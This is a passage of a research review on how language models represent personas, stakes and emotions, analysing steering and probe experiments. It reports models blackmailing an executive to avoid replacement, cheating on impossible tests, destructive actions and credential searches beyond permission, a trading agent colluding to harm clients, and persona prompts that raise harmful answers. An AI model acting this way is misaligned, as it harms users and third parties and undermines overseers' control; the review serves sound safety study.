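If models represent characters, we should be able to find and change those representations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues did this for single traits, including evil, flattering the user and making things up, by finding a direction in the model's activations for each one. According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these directions to the activations brings out the trait. System prompts, examples in the prompt and further training all move the activations along the same directions, as we would expect if each of them changes the character. The direction for evil also breaks down into features for insults, manipulation and conspiracy theories, which are active when ordinary text contains such material. The trait therefore seems to consist largely of concepts that the model had before tuning.

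Lu and colleagues mapped whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They then looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most.

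The main direction was much the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the edge of the range, next to the consultants, whereas on the other main directions it was nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an *Assistant Axis*:

v = (mean activations of the default Assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

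The list of roles probably influenced this result. A list with many ghosts and leviathans will produce a direction that separates ghosts from office workers, and a list of 275 professions might have put a different direction first. The directions that distinguish the roles also explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations when the models answered ordinary chat messages. Much of the remaining variation presumably reflects the topics of the answers.

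Steering a model along the axis changes its behavior. The researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, which models usually adopt while still identifying as an AI. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma. The axis thus seems to control how completely a model takes on a role.

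Steering toward the Assistant also weakens the effect of a written role, which is a harder test for a proposed mechanism. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with a harmful request, such as an extremist. The personas raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5–4.5% to 65–89%, depending on the model. Steering lowered the rate substantially. The models mostly still answered, but they redirected the request toward something harmless.

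A gentler method, *activation capping*, intervenes only when a model has moved too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of many settings using the same tests.

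The axis measures distance from the Assistant but doesn't show which character has replaced it. The roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. The experiments also don't explain how roles affect accuracy. Lu and colleagues checked that capping didn't lower scores on mathematics and exam questions, but they didn't test whether it cancels a role's effect on those scores. Someone could test this by assigning a model the role of "math rookie" and giving it algebra problems with and without capping. If capping restored the lost accuracy, the role would have lowered it by moving the model along the axis.

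Part of the axis seems to predate tuning. Lu and colleagues took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they continued openings such as "My job is to". When steered toward the Assistant, the continuations described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a spiritual calling. This is hard to explain if tuning created the axis. The continuations didn't describe an AI, however, so tuning probably attached that identity to an existing idea of a helpful professional.

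They also found that the main role directions in Gemma's base model were nearly identical to those in the tuned one. This is weaker evidence, because the base model was reading answers that the tuned model had written, and some of the similarity must come from the shared text. Probes detect emotion equally well in base and tuned models, which *Whether, Not Which* likewise counts as support for the persona selection model. But the tuning and salience accounts are also compatible with a model learning about emotions before tuning. They differ from the character account on what the model does with that knowledge.

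Of these experiments, the longer conversations come closest to testing stated stakes. Another model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four topics. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when the topic was coding or writing, and drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Their position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, so a single emotional message may shift it. But these simulated users described trauma and loneliness at length, and a sentence about the user's career may well not have this effect.

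### What is left of the Assistant in an assigned role?

Inside a tuned model, an assigned role looks more like the Assistant with something added than like one of the separate characters in the mixture formula. *Many Are My Names*, from August 2026, describes this in Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model. The model replied to emotional messages as itself and in four roles: a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot, and a dog called Poppy. In a third setting, it wrote stories whose characters expressed emotions.

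The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations in three layers. They kept features that were active often enough and differed between settings, and for most of them also checked that rewording the instruction didn't switch them off. They then steered with each remaining feature to find out what it did. The number of features that two settings had in common was:

| Layer | Assistant and roles | Assistant and stories | Roles and stories |
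|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| 17 | 44 | 7 | 14 |
| 22 | 24 | 4 | 7 |

Some of the features produce behavior typical of the Assistant. One, in layer 17, makes the model validate the user's feelings, and it was active in at least 99.5% of replies by the Assistant and by each of the four roles. Another, in layer 9, makes the model describe itself as artificial, and it was active in 47% to 99% of replies, depending on the role. Apart from the layer 9 feature, the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of the stories. The features that distinguished the roles were mostly in later layers, such as one for a childlike tone in Poppy and one for the concept of "teacher" in Jane. The researchers conclude that the roles keep a core of the Assistant that story characters lack. They confirmed their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B.

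The contrast with stories is less clear than it appears, because the settings differ in more than who is speaking. In the Assistant and role settings, a user expresses an emotion and the model replies. In the story setting, the user only asks for a story, so there is nobody to comfort. A feature for validating the user's feelings would be inactive there even if the model produced story characters the same way it produces roles. A better comparison would have a character in a story answer the same upset message in dialogue. The overlap between the Assistant and the roles doesn't depend on this comparison, although the shared user messages probably account for some of the overlap.

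*Many Are My Names* also identifies two features in layer 9 that distinguish speaking as a character from describing one. The clearer one was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's replies, 45% of Jane's, at least 97.5% of those in the other roles, and all of the stories. When the researchers suppressed it, the text read as though the Assistant was explaining how it would play the part. They call the state associated with these features *Immersive Simulation Mode*.

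The same feature sometimes activated when the model had no role. This happened most with messages that expressed stress (up to 23% of replies) or anger (up to 16%), and in some of these replies the Assistant became theatrical or added stage directions. Emotional text can therefore change how the Assistant speaks, though it usually did not. Stated stakes would have to be quite emotional to have this effect, and the experiment did not measure whether the replies were correct.

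*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) supports a similar view with experiments on whether a model recognizes its own writing. When the model played a distinctive persona, it used the Assistant as a reference point in these judgments, but as the Assistant it had no such reference point. If a role is a modified Assistant, it may change the model's voice without changing its skill at algebra. That could explain why ChatGPT did as well on algebra in the role of a farmer as in that of a mathematician.

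### Do roles change empathy through an empathy direction?

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a role that makes a model less empathetic, such as a cynical one, moves the activations along the direction that separates empathetic from unempathetic text. It mostly did not find this shift.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B reply to posts from people seeking emotional support. Trained classifiers scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three qualities: expressing concern, showing understanding, and asking about the person's experience. For each quality, they took 100 replies that had it and 100 that lacked it, and computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 15. Adding a direction raised the intended score in all three models, so the directions do influence behavior. But they weren't independent. In Llama, for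 instance, the direction for asking questions raised that score by 0.57 but lowered the score for concern by 0.225.

Assigning a role changed the scores too, sometimes by much more than steering did. These are the changes in the score for concern, compared with the role of "a person":

| Role | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic person | +0.175 | +0.095 | +0.155 |
| Cynical person | −0.550 | −0.735 | −0.385 |
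| Engineer | −0.175 | −0.270 | −0.125 |
| Psychotherapist | −0.080 | −0.035 | −0.120 |

Yet the activations hardly moved along the direction for concern. The largest change in their cosine similarity with it, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.055. To test all three directions together, Ha and colleagues calculated

f = ‖Qᵀd‖² / ‖d‖²

where d is the average change in activations that a role causes and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the three directions. The fraction f is 1 if the change lies entirely within their span and 0 if it lies entirely outside. On average across the roles it was between 2.6% and 3.1%, depending on the model.

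The overlap is larger than those figures suggest. Because f uses squared lengths, 3% means that the part of the change within the span is about 17% (√0.03) as long as the whole change. Three random directions would capture less than 0.1%, so the overlap is more than 30 times what we would expect by chance. A role also changes vocabulary, subject matter and how the model refers to itself, so we had no reason to expect most of the change to concern empathy. The small part within the span could still be what lowers the score.

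Ha and colleagues did not test whether removing the three directions from the activations of the cynical role would return its concern to normal. If it did, that would suggest the role changes concern through those directions after all. They did add the direction for concern to some roles, but that can't answer the question. They also built the directions from the last token of each reply but measured the effect of roles as an average over all the tokens of a reply, and that difference alone could make two measurements of the same thing disagree.

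Even so, the result is a problem for one version of the character account, in which a character is a set of general traits and a role strengthens or weakens each one. The cynical role fits that version best, because it showed the clearest joint change in score and in movement along the direction for concern. The occupations and demographic roles fit it poorly. The result also affects how to interpret the findings on persona vectors and the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues built their axis partly from role prompts, so it's not surprising that role prompts move activations along it. Ha and colleagues built their directions from replies with no assigned role, so theirs is the stricter test.

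A defender of this account could reply that each role has its own representation, which general trait directions miss. There is some support for this, because after the researchers removed the three directions, five others accounted for 27% to 30% of the remaining variation, so what remained was not just noise. But nobody knows what those five directions represent. If any structured change in the activations counts as a change of character, this kind of test can no longer disprove the account.

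### What could refute the character account?

The idea that a model simulates a character can explain almost any behavior, even opposite effects of the same role in two models. Assigning the role of a psychotherapist lowered Llama's score for showing understanding by 0.27 and raised Qwen's by 0.20. Someone who holds this view could attribute the rise to a therapist's insight and the fall to professional reserve.

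One of Marks and colleagues' main pieces of evidence for the persona selection model is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it more likely to say that it wants to harm people. Their explanation is that malicious people write such code, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. A reader of their post objected that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. If the trained model had stayed harmless, that result would have seemed to support the persona selection model just as well.

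One of the three researchers replied that the training examples weren't ordinary mistakes, since the model added glaring vulnerabilities for no apparent reason. The researcher also pointed out that the prediction is about an increase in malicious behavior over the original model, whatever its starting level. For example, if 1% of possible characters are malicious, and they are twice as likely as the others to write the code, seeing the code doubles their share to about 2%, which is still a small minority. The reply defends the predicted direction of the change but doesn't give its size, so a very weak effect and a very strong one would both count as successes.

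When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. This is good evidence that models infer a speaker from narrow clues, because the opposite result would have been hard to present as support for that idea. But the evidence comes from training, and a prompt may not work the same way.

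Marks and colleagues accept that behavior very unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their account, but they also offer explanations for it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered no, then yes, and apologized. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. They similarly describe meaningless strings that defeat a model's safety training as exploiting faults in the simulation. These explanations may be right, but each one removes a result that could have refuted the account. The finding that slashes improve a model's mathematics could be explained away in the same way.

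The character account also needs a rule for when a character's limits apply, since the role of a "math rookie" lowered ChatGPT's algebra score and the role of a farmer did not. Perhaps a role lowers accuracy only when the prompt mentions competence directly, but that would also fit the tuning account. To separate the two accounts, researchers could describe a person who plainly can't do algebra, such as a six-year-old talking about school, without using any word for incompetence. The character account predicts that accuracy would drop in both base and tuned models, provided the text makes clear who is answering.

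Researchers could also ask the model itself for predictions. Before running any test questions, they could show it 50 role prompts and ask it to predict how well each person described would do on the exam. They would then give the model the exam in each role and compare its scores with the predictions. If the predictions did no better than a ranking based on prompt length or on the number of words about skill, a change of character would be a poor explanation of the differences in accuracy.

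The strictest test for stakes would again involve changing the model's internal activations. Researchers could use stories about frightened people, with no threats to an AI, to find a direction in those activations that represents fear. They could then subtract that direction while the model answers questions under a threat of shutdown. If this calmed the model's tone but did not change its accuracy, the character's fear would explain the threat's effect on tone but not its effect on accuracy.

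## Does the model represent the stakes, and does that representation drive its behavior?

Language models represent how much is at stake in a conversation, and steering them along related directions can greatly change what they do. It's less clear whether written stakes change behavior through those directions. In the study that compared the two most closely, a trading agent colluded more when another bank talked about losses and blame. When the researcher instead added internal states associated with loss and blame throughout the simulation, the agent refused to collude. No one seems to have tested whether steering toward high stakes affects accuracy.

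### Reading stakes from activations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. This category is broader than stated stakes, because a question about chest pain is high-stakes even if the user never mentions what depends on the answer.

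GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and its first attempts relied heavily on a few telltale words, so the researchers had it invent situations first, then write requests about them in various tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily from words like "minor" or "trivial". One low-stakes example describes hungry friends waiting "in agony" while the group argues about where to have dinner.

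The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random high-stakes conversation a higher score than a random low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best probe used layer 31 of 80 and averaged more than 0.95 on development sets of conversations from other sources. But when its threshold was set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, it flagged only 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best language model used as a monitor flagged 55%.

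Probes that combined information from every token did better than those that used only the last one, which suggests that stakes are usually a property of the whole situation. However, GPT-4o also labeled the test conversations, and people checked only some of the labels. The results therefore show only that Llama's activations contain information that matches GPT-4o's judgment of the stakes.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on some of the same examples with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was best at layer 20 of 32, where the strongest probe reached 0.996 on held-out examples of the same kind. On real conversations between people and assistants, the best probe reached only 0.774, compared with about 0.96 for the larger Llama on the same set. Model size, which Bajwa and Poesio suggest as the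 explanation, probably accounts for only part of this gap. McKenzie and colleagues had found just a small difference between models of 8 and 70 billion parameters (0.887 against 0.916).

### Steering toward higher stakes

Bajwa and Poesio then tested whether the stakes direction does anything. They scaled it so that a strength of 1 would move the average low-stakes example onto the average high-stakes one. As the model read a low-stakes conversation, they added the direction at the conversation's tokens, then asked the model whether the stakes were high. They measured the effect as

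NIE = (PD_steered − PD_low) / (PD_high − PD_low)

where PD is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". Suppose PD is −0.6 for low-stakes conversations, 0.4 for high-stakes ones, and 0.12 for low-stakes ones with steering. The effect is then 0.72 / 1.0, so steering has closed 72% of the gap. That is also what they found at strength 1 on real conversations. At strength 2 the effect was 1.34, which means that the model rated steered low-stakes conversations as more serious than it rated real high-stakes ones.

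Steering worked best in layers 6 to 10, well before the layer where detection was best. One likely reason is that the researchers changed only the conversation's tokens, while the model gave its verdict at a later token. Attention had to carry the change to that later token, and it may have mostly finished doing so by layer 20. This fits the persona experiment in the same model, where overwriting what attention reads in layers 9 to 20 produced the style of the nurse Priya. A probe benefits from later layers because they have had more chance to combine details of the situation. The layer where a probe reads a property best is therefore a poor guide to where the model uses that property.

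The model's replies changed much less than its verdicts. Bajwa and Poesio had the steered model write the assistant's next reply, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated from 1 to 10 how much it showed awareness of high stakes. For conversations like those in the training examples, the rating rose from 4.1 without steering to 7.5 at strength 2. For real conversations, it rose only from 1.7 to 2.4, and the replies became less coherent. The steered model classified these conversations as serious, but its replies showed little more awareness of the stakes than without steering. Each average covers just 24 replies, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

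*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (Cahyono and Subramanian, 2025) reported a clearer change in behavior in an earlier experiment on Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers built a direction from 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts. They write that adding it made answers more cautious and subtracting it made them more directive. But their evidence consists of sample answers, some of them off topic. When asked whether to take a 20-minute walk or do some stretching, the steered model advised the user to think carefully before buying a laptop. The high-stakes prompts were about subjects such as investments and quitting a job, so the direction may well have encoded both money and stakes. Low-stakes questions about the same subjects would have been a better comparison.

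Neither steering study measured accuracy. A study that does will have to separate the effect of stakes from the damage that steering can cause by itself. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which moderate steering toward other traits lowered MMLU scores by a couple of percentage points, and in which the same vector had opposite effects on different prompts. A two-point drop from steering with a stakes vector would be weak evidence that stakes affect accuracy unless a random vector of the same size lowered the score by less.

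### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Threats often describe frightening situations, so researchers can also study threats through the directions that represent emotions in a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affect some of its most harmful behavior.

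The researchers, who work at Anthropic, listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story, when the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions:

v_e = μ_e − μ̄

The stories for every emotion covered the same topics, so differences in topic should mostly cancel out. Finally, they took emotionally neutral conversations, found the main directions u₁, u₂, … along which activations varied there, and removed those directions from each vector:

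v_e ← v_e − Σᵢ (uᵢ · v_e) uᵢ

This removes much of the ordinary variation between texts that has nothing to do with emotion.

To check that the vectors respond to meaning, the researchers wrote prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, says all the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which can be fatal. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the two prompts. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, and the difference was largest just before the model's reply. The user sounds cheerful in both versions and neither number is frightening by itself, so the vector must reflect what the dose means for the user.

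The same vectors are active whether the model represents the emotions of the Assistant, a user or a character in a story, and they mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state, using a classifier trained on dialogues in which speakers hid their feelings or talked about something else. It did well on held-out dialogues, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so the researchers did not trust it.

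If a threat changes the Assistant's state, as the character account suggests, the model may do this by attending to the threat whenever it becomes relevant. It probably doesn't keep a constant level of fear in its activations. This matters for interpreting steering, because adding a fear vector at every token creates the kind of constant state that the researchers did not find.

### Blackmail and cheating

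In the best-known experiment, the model plays an email assistant called Alex at a company. It learns from emails that a new AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognized the scenario as a test too often to ever attempt blackmail. They added or subtracted emotion vectors at a strength of 0.05, meaning that the added vector was 5% as long as a typical residual-stream vector:

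| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Agitation doesn't explain it either, since steering away from nervousness made blackmail more common, and the model then showed few moral doubts. Steering toward anger increased blackmail at low strength, but at higher strength the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it.

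The second experiment used seven coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution can pass. Raising the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 increased cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Raising "calm" over the same range reduced it from about 65% to 10%. The 5% rate comes from strongly suppressing desperation, so the rise to 70% overstates how much extra desperation adds to the model's normal behavior. On one task, which required adding up a list impossibly fast, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time. It cheated 100% of the time at a strength of +0.05 and 0% at −0.05.

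The tone of the model's reasoning did not always show what caused its behavior. When the researchers steered the model toward desperation, it cheated on the list task in calm, methodical prose. When they steered it away from calm, it wrote in capitals and its reasoning included the question of whether it was supposed to cheat. Steering with a vector can therefore change a model's decision without changing its tone. Assigned roles can have the opposite effect, changing only the tone.

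These results support a causal role for desperation better than most steering experiments would, because the scenario already contains a threat to the model. In one version of the scenario, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model read about the coming restrictions. Across six versions, it was also more active on the prompts that led to more blackmail. Steering against the vector stopped the blackmail.

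The last of these findings is weaker than it looks, because steering by a fixed amount can do more than cancel the threat's effect. Suppose the model's position along the desperation direction is 1 without a threat and 3 with one. Subtracting 2 would cancel the threat's effect on that direction, but subtracting 5 would leave the position at −2, lower than it was without a threat. Blackmail might then stop even if the threat had caused it through something other than desperation. Steering toward happiness, sadness or calm also lowered the blackmail rate, and since blackmail takes some planning, many kinds of disruption might prevent it. Disruption is a less plausible explanation for the cases where steering increased blackmail.

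Evidence from smaller models is limited. Usman built "pressure" and "calm" vectors and tested them on four prompts that offered a choice between a shortcut and an honest option. In a model with 2 billion parameters, pressure raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and calm lowered it to 44.8%. In the 0.8-billion-parameter model, pressure instead lowered the probability from 15.8% to 11.8%, and calm raised it to 27.2%. Usman rightly treats these results as only suggestive, since they come from four prompts. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked as expected in all nine models tested, but its figures are increases in the activation of the target emotion, which are weak evidence about whether a model would make different choices.

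### Emotions or situations?

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, complicates the link between emotions and misbehavior. Researchers examined why an earlier version sometimes took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. They cut off real coding sessions just before such an action and let the model continue while steering it in various ways. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering toward frustration or paranoia made them less common.

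The researchers attribute this to deliberation. Negative emotions made the model more likely to stop and think before acting, and when it did, it usually noticed the risk. Vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the same effect. This may be why calm prevented blackmail in one model while peacefulness encouraged destructive actions in another. In the coding sessions, the model was already about to act, so pausing could protect the user, whereas blackmail required it to come up with a drastic plan. The comparison is loose because both the models and the tasks differed.

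The same investigation found a feature for "unsafe and risky code" whose effect depended on how strongly it was active. In one session, it was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When researchers suppressed the feature, the model worked on the task by ordinary means and never considered the search. When they amplified it strongly, the model often identified the task as unsafe and refused. More activity in a representation of wrongdoing therefore doesn't always lead to more wrongdoing, because it can also make the wrongdoing easier for the model to recognize.

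Activation of the desperation vector was still associated with cheating in Mythos Preview. It rose as the model repeatedly failed a task, then fell once the model found a way to trick the test. Peiris argues that this pattern may have nothing to do with emotion (*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, 2026). The vector could represent the situation the model is in, such as running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperate people would partly overlap with one for having few options. Its activation would then fall when the model finds a trick, because the model has an option again.

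Peiris argues that a desperate agent should sound desperate, yet the model wrote calmly while desperation made it cheat. This isn't convincing, since people can act out of desperation while staying composed. Peiris also notes that the model's "satisfied" vector became more active as it presented a wrong proof of something that can't be proved, although it had achieved nothing. But a person who believed a wrong proof would be satisfied too.

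Peiris's proposed tests are more useful. Anthropic had studied episodes in which the model concealed its rule-breaking, but for those episodes it reported only sparse autoencoder features and generated descriptions of activations. If the emotion vectors were inactive in those episodes while features for concealment were strongly active, emotion vectors would be missing something important. Researchers could also check whether features for cheating become active before desperation rises. If they do, desperation probably doesn't cause the cheating.

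The two interpretations often predict the same response to stated stakes. For example, a threat of shutdown would frighten a character, and it also describes a situation with few options. The predictions differ when a prompt changes the emotion or the options but not both. A neutral notice that no further attempts are possible removes options with hardly any emotion, while a tearful plea to try hard adds emotion and leaves the options unchanged. If only the notice made a model cheat more, Peiris's interpretation would fit better.

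### A trading agent under loss and blame

*A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), an exploratory study still in progress in November 2026, provides the strongest evidence against equating a prompt's effect with a steering effect. Gemma 3 12B played a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation based on a real antitrust case. An agent at UBS asked it to help move the price. The trader's clients had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a set level, so pushing the price down would trigger these sales and cost the clients money.

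UBS made six such requests in each simulated run, or episode. Margolin kept the requests the same but varied the wording around them. The neutral version of the first request was "Can you help me push silver down?" The loss version added that both banks would otherwise be "underwater", and the blame version also made the trader personally responsible for changing that. The gain and credit versions did the same with profits. The trader counted as going along with a request if it traded in the direction UBS wanted, whatever it wrote. Over ten episodes for each wording, it went along with 5% of the neutral requests, 25% of the loss requests and 33% of the blame requests.

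Margolin planned this comparison in advance, and the differences for loss and blame are statistically clear, but they may not extend to other models. In Ministral 3 14B, the trader went along with 27% of neutral requests, 23% of those about losses and 33% of those that included blame, and none of these differences was significant. That test used only five episodes for each wording, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

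A warning from the trader's own management, which is closer to the threats people put in prompts, had a different result. In one memo, management reported a $4 million loss and warned that the desk would close after another loss. The trader then bought and sold an average of 349,000 ounces a day before UBS's first message of the day, compared with 18,000 under a neutral memo. But it complied with none of UBS's 30 requests.

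The two kinds of loss message changed the model's activations in similar ways in early layers. At layer 12, the changes caused by the memo and by UBS's wording had a cosine similarity of 0.59. For comparison, two estimates of the UBS change had a similarity of 0.80 with each other. By layer 47, the similarity between the memo and UBS changes had fallen to −0.52. A probe for "loss" at layer 12 would probably detect both messages, but it could not distinguish which one leads to collusion.

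### Adding the states without the words

In the second phase, Margolin added internal states to the model and looked for the same change in behavior. Most of these states came from four-page documents full of emotional fragments, such as "We lost everything" for loss and "It's all your fault" for blame, rather than from UBS's messages. Margolin recorded the model's activations after it read an emotional document, subtracted the activations recorded after it read a neutral one, and added the difference at layer 22, scaled to twice its natural size.

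Some runs kept a state switched on for the whole episode. Another test switched it on for a single decision, in which UBS asked the trader to sell through a particular stop-loss order. This table shows how often the trader did what UBS wanted:

| | Comparison | Loss | Blame | Gain | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS's wording, whole episodes | 5% (neutral wording) | 25% | 33% | 10% | 18% |
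| Added state, whole episodes | 13% (no state) | 7% | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Added state, one decision | 1 of 10 (no state) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

When the loss or blame state was added for whole episodes, the trader refused all 60 requests in writing, called them collusion, manipulation or a crime, and said it would report UBS. It refused 3 of 30 with no added state and none of 30 with a random direction. The 60 refusals come from ten episodes, and a trader that has refused once is likely to refuse again, so they are far from independent. The increases for gain and credit are less certain (p = 0.051 for the two together).

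At the single decision, the same loss and blame states made the trader sell in 18 of 20 replies, while a random direction of the same size never did so. The positive states, gain and credit, were just as effective.

Margolin attributes the reversal to the conversation that builds up. A state that stays on affects every reply, and the trader reads its own earlier replies before each new one. By the time UBS made its first request, the trader had already answered several years of chat messages under the loss state. The conversation before the single decision was friendlier. UBS and a third bank had shown the trader how to profit from client stops, and the trader had since sold some silver at each stop UBS mentioned. When Margolin put the same request into episodes where a state had been on from the start, the loss and blame traders refused and the gain trader sold. However, each state produced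 only one reply, so the result illustrates the explanation more than it tests it.

The refusals also did not always carry over into action. In its own episode, the trader with the loss state condemned UBS's conduct in 19 replies but still sold 500,000 ounces at each stop UBS named.

### Did the words work through their own internal trace?

The states left by the documents can't explain how UBS's wording worked, because they point in a different direction from the states left by that wording. The cosine similarity between the state left by a loss document and the state left by UBS's loss wording was between 0.01 and 0.05, no higher than for mismatched types of document. The first two rows of the table therefore compare two different things with the same name, so they don't show that UBS's wording raised collusion in spite of the state it created.

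Margolin also tested whether the difference between the model's activations after a loss-worded request and after a neutral one affects collusion. Adding this difference at layer 12 should have made collusion more likely, and subtracting it from runs with the loss wording should have made it less likely. Both effects were significant but in the opposite direction. Compared with random directions, adding the difference lowered the probability of collusion by 6.4 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 9.2 points.

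A later search found a closer match for blame. At one decision, the trace of the blame message made the trader sell in 6 or 7 of 10 replies. At layer 16, it raised the probability of going along with the January requests from 36.1% to 50.3%, about as much as the words did (47.6%). But Margolin chose the layer after trying 20, which made a close match more likely to turn up by chance. Over whole episodes, the trader went along with 13% of requests with the trace, compared with 5% with neutral wording alone and 33% with the blame wording. The 13% comes from only five episodes, too few to tell whether the increase is real.

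The earlier conversation seems to account for much of the missing effect. Margolin took saved decisions and changed either UBS's latest request or everything before it, then read the probability that the trader's next order would go UBS's way. With neutral wording throughout, it was 18.3%. The other results were:

| Wording | Only the latest request | Only the earlier conversation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
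| Loss | 29.7% | 43.5% | 46.0% |
| Blame | 26.6% | 44.5% | 54.3% |
| Gain | 24.6% | 41.1% | 40.5% |
| Credit | 25.9% | 33.5% | 36.3% |

For loss and blame, the earlier conversation, which included the trader's own words, mattered more than the latest request. In a related test, replacing all of the trader's chat replies with ones that agreed with UBS raised the probability by 14.6 points. Adding the difference that the changed records made to the model's activations, without changing any text, moved it by at most 0.7 points. The records could still have acted through the activations, since everything does, but not through one vector that Margolin could add at the moment of decision. The model can attend to many earlier positions separately, which a single vector may not capture.

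These probabilities only imperfectly predict what the trader does. A history of gain wording raised them almost as much as a history of loss wording, but led to far less collusion in actual episodes. This may be because Margolin measured the probabilities after a fixed, neutral line of reasoning. When the trader wrote its own reasoning, it named the misconduct in 38% of the requests with gain wording and in none with loss wording, and it never went along with a request when it had named the misconduct. Loss wording may therefore work partly by making the trader less likely to write down an objection, an effect that can't be measured when the reasoning is fixed.

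### From a steering effect to a prompt's route

Margolin found another direction that did control the decision. It was the average internal state of traders that went along minus the average internal state of those that didn't. Adding it at layer 24 raised the probability of going along by 14.0 percentage points more than adding random directions did. This shows that the decision is tied to an internal difference that researchers can manipulate, but it doesn't show what produced that difference. Loss wording, blame wording or a friendly chat could have produced it.

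A probe can't settle whether a representation drives behavior either. In one test, Margolin switched on an emotional state and then pushed the model toward holding its position. A probe trained to predict collusion flagged all four emotional states before the push and none afterward. Yet the trader still sold through the stop in 94% of replies with the loss state and 96% with the blame state.

The blackmail results leave a similar but smaller gap. Sofroniew and colleagues built their desperation vector from stories, as Margolin built the emotional states from documents. But they also found that the vector became more active when the model read about the threat, so the two overlap at least partly. They didn't report how much of the threat's effect passes through that overlap.

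Researchers could measure this by running the scenario once with the threat and once with a neutral matched control. As the model processes the threat, they would change only its position along the desperation direction v (scaled to length 1), setting it to the position from the neutral run:

h_threat ← h_threat + [(h_neutral − h_threat) · v] v

This change can't overshoot, as steering by a fixed amount can. If the threat raises blackmail from 5% to 22% and this change brings it back to 5%, the threat works through desperation. If blackmail stays near 22%, the threat works mainly through something else, even though adding desperation can raise the rate to 72%. In longer tasks, researchers would also have to make the change from the start and let the model write its own replies, because earlier replies written without the change would still reflect the threat's influence.

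## Are the effects produced by instruction tuning?

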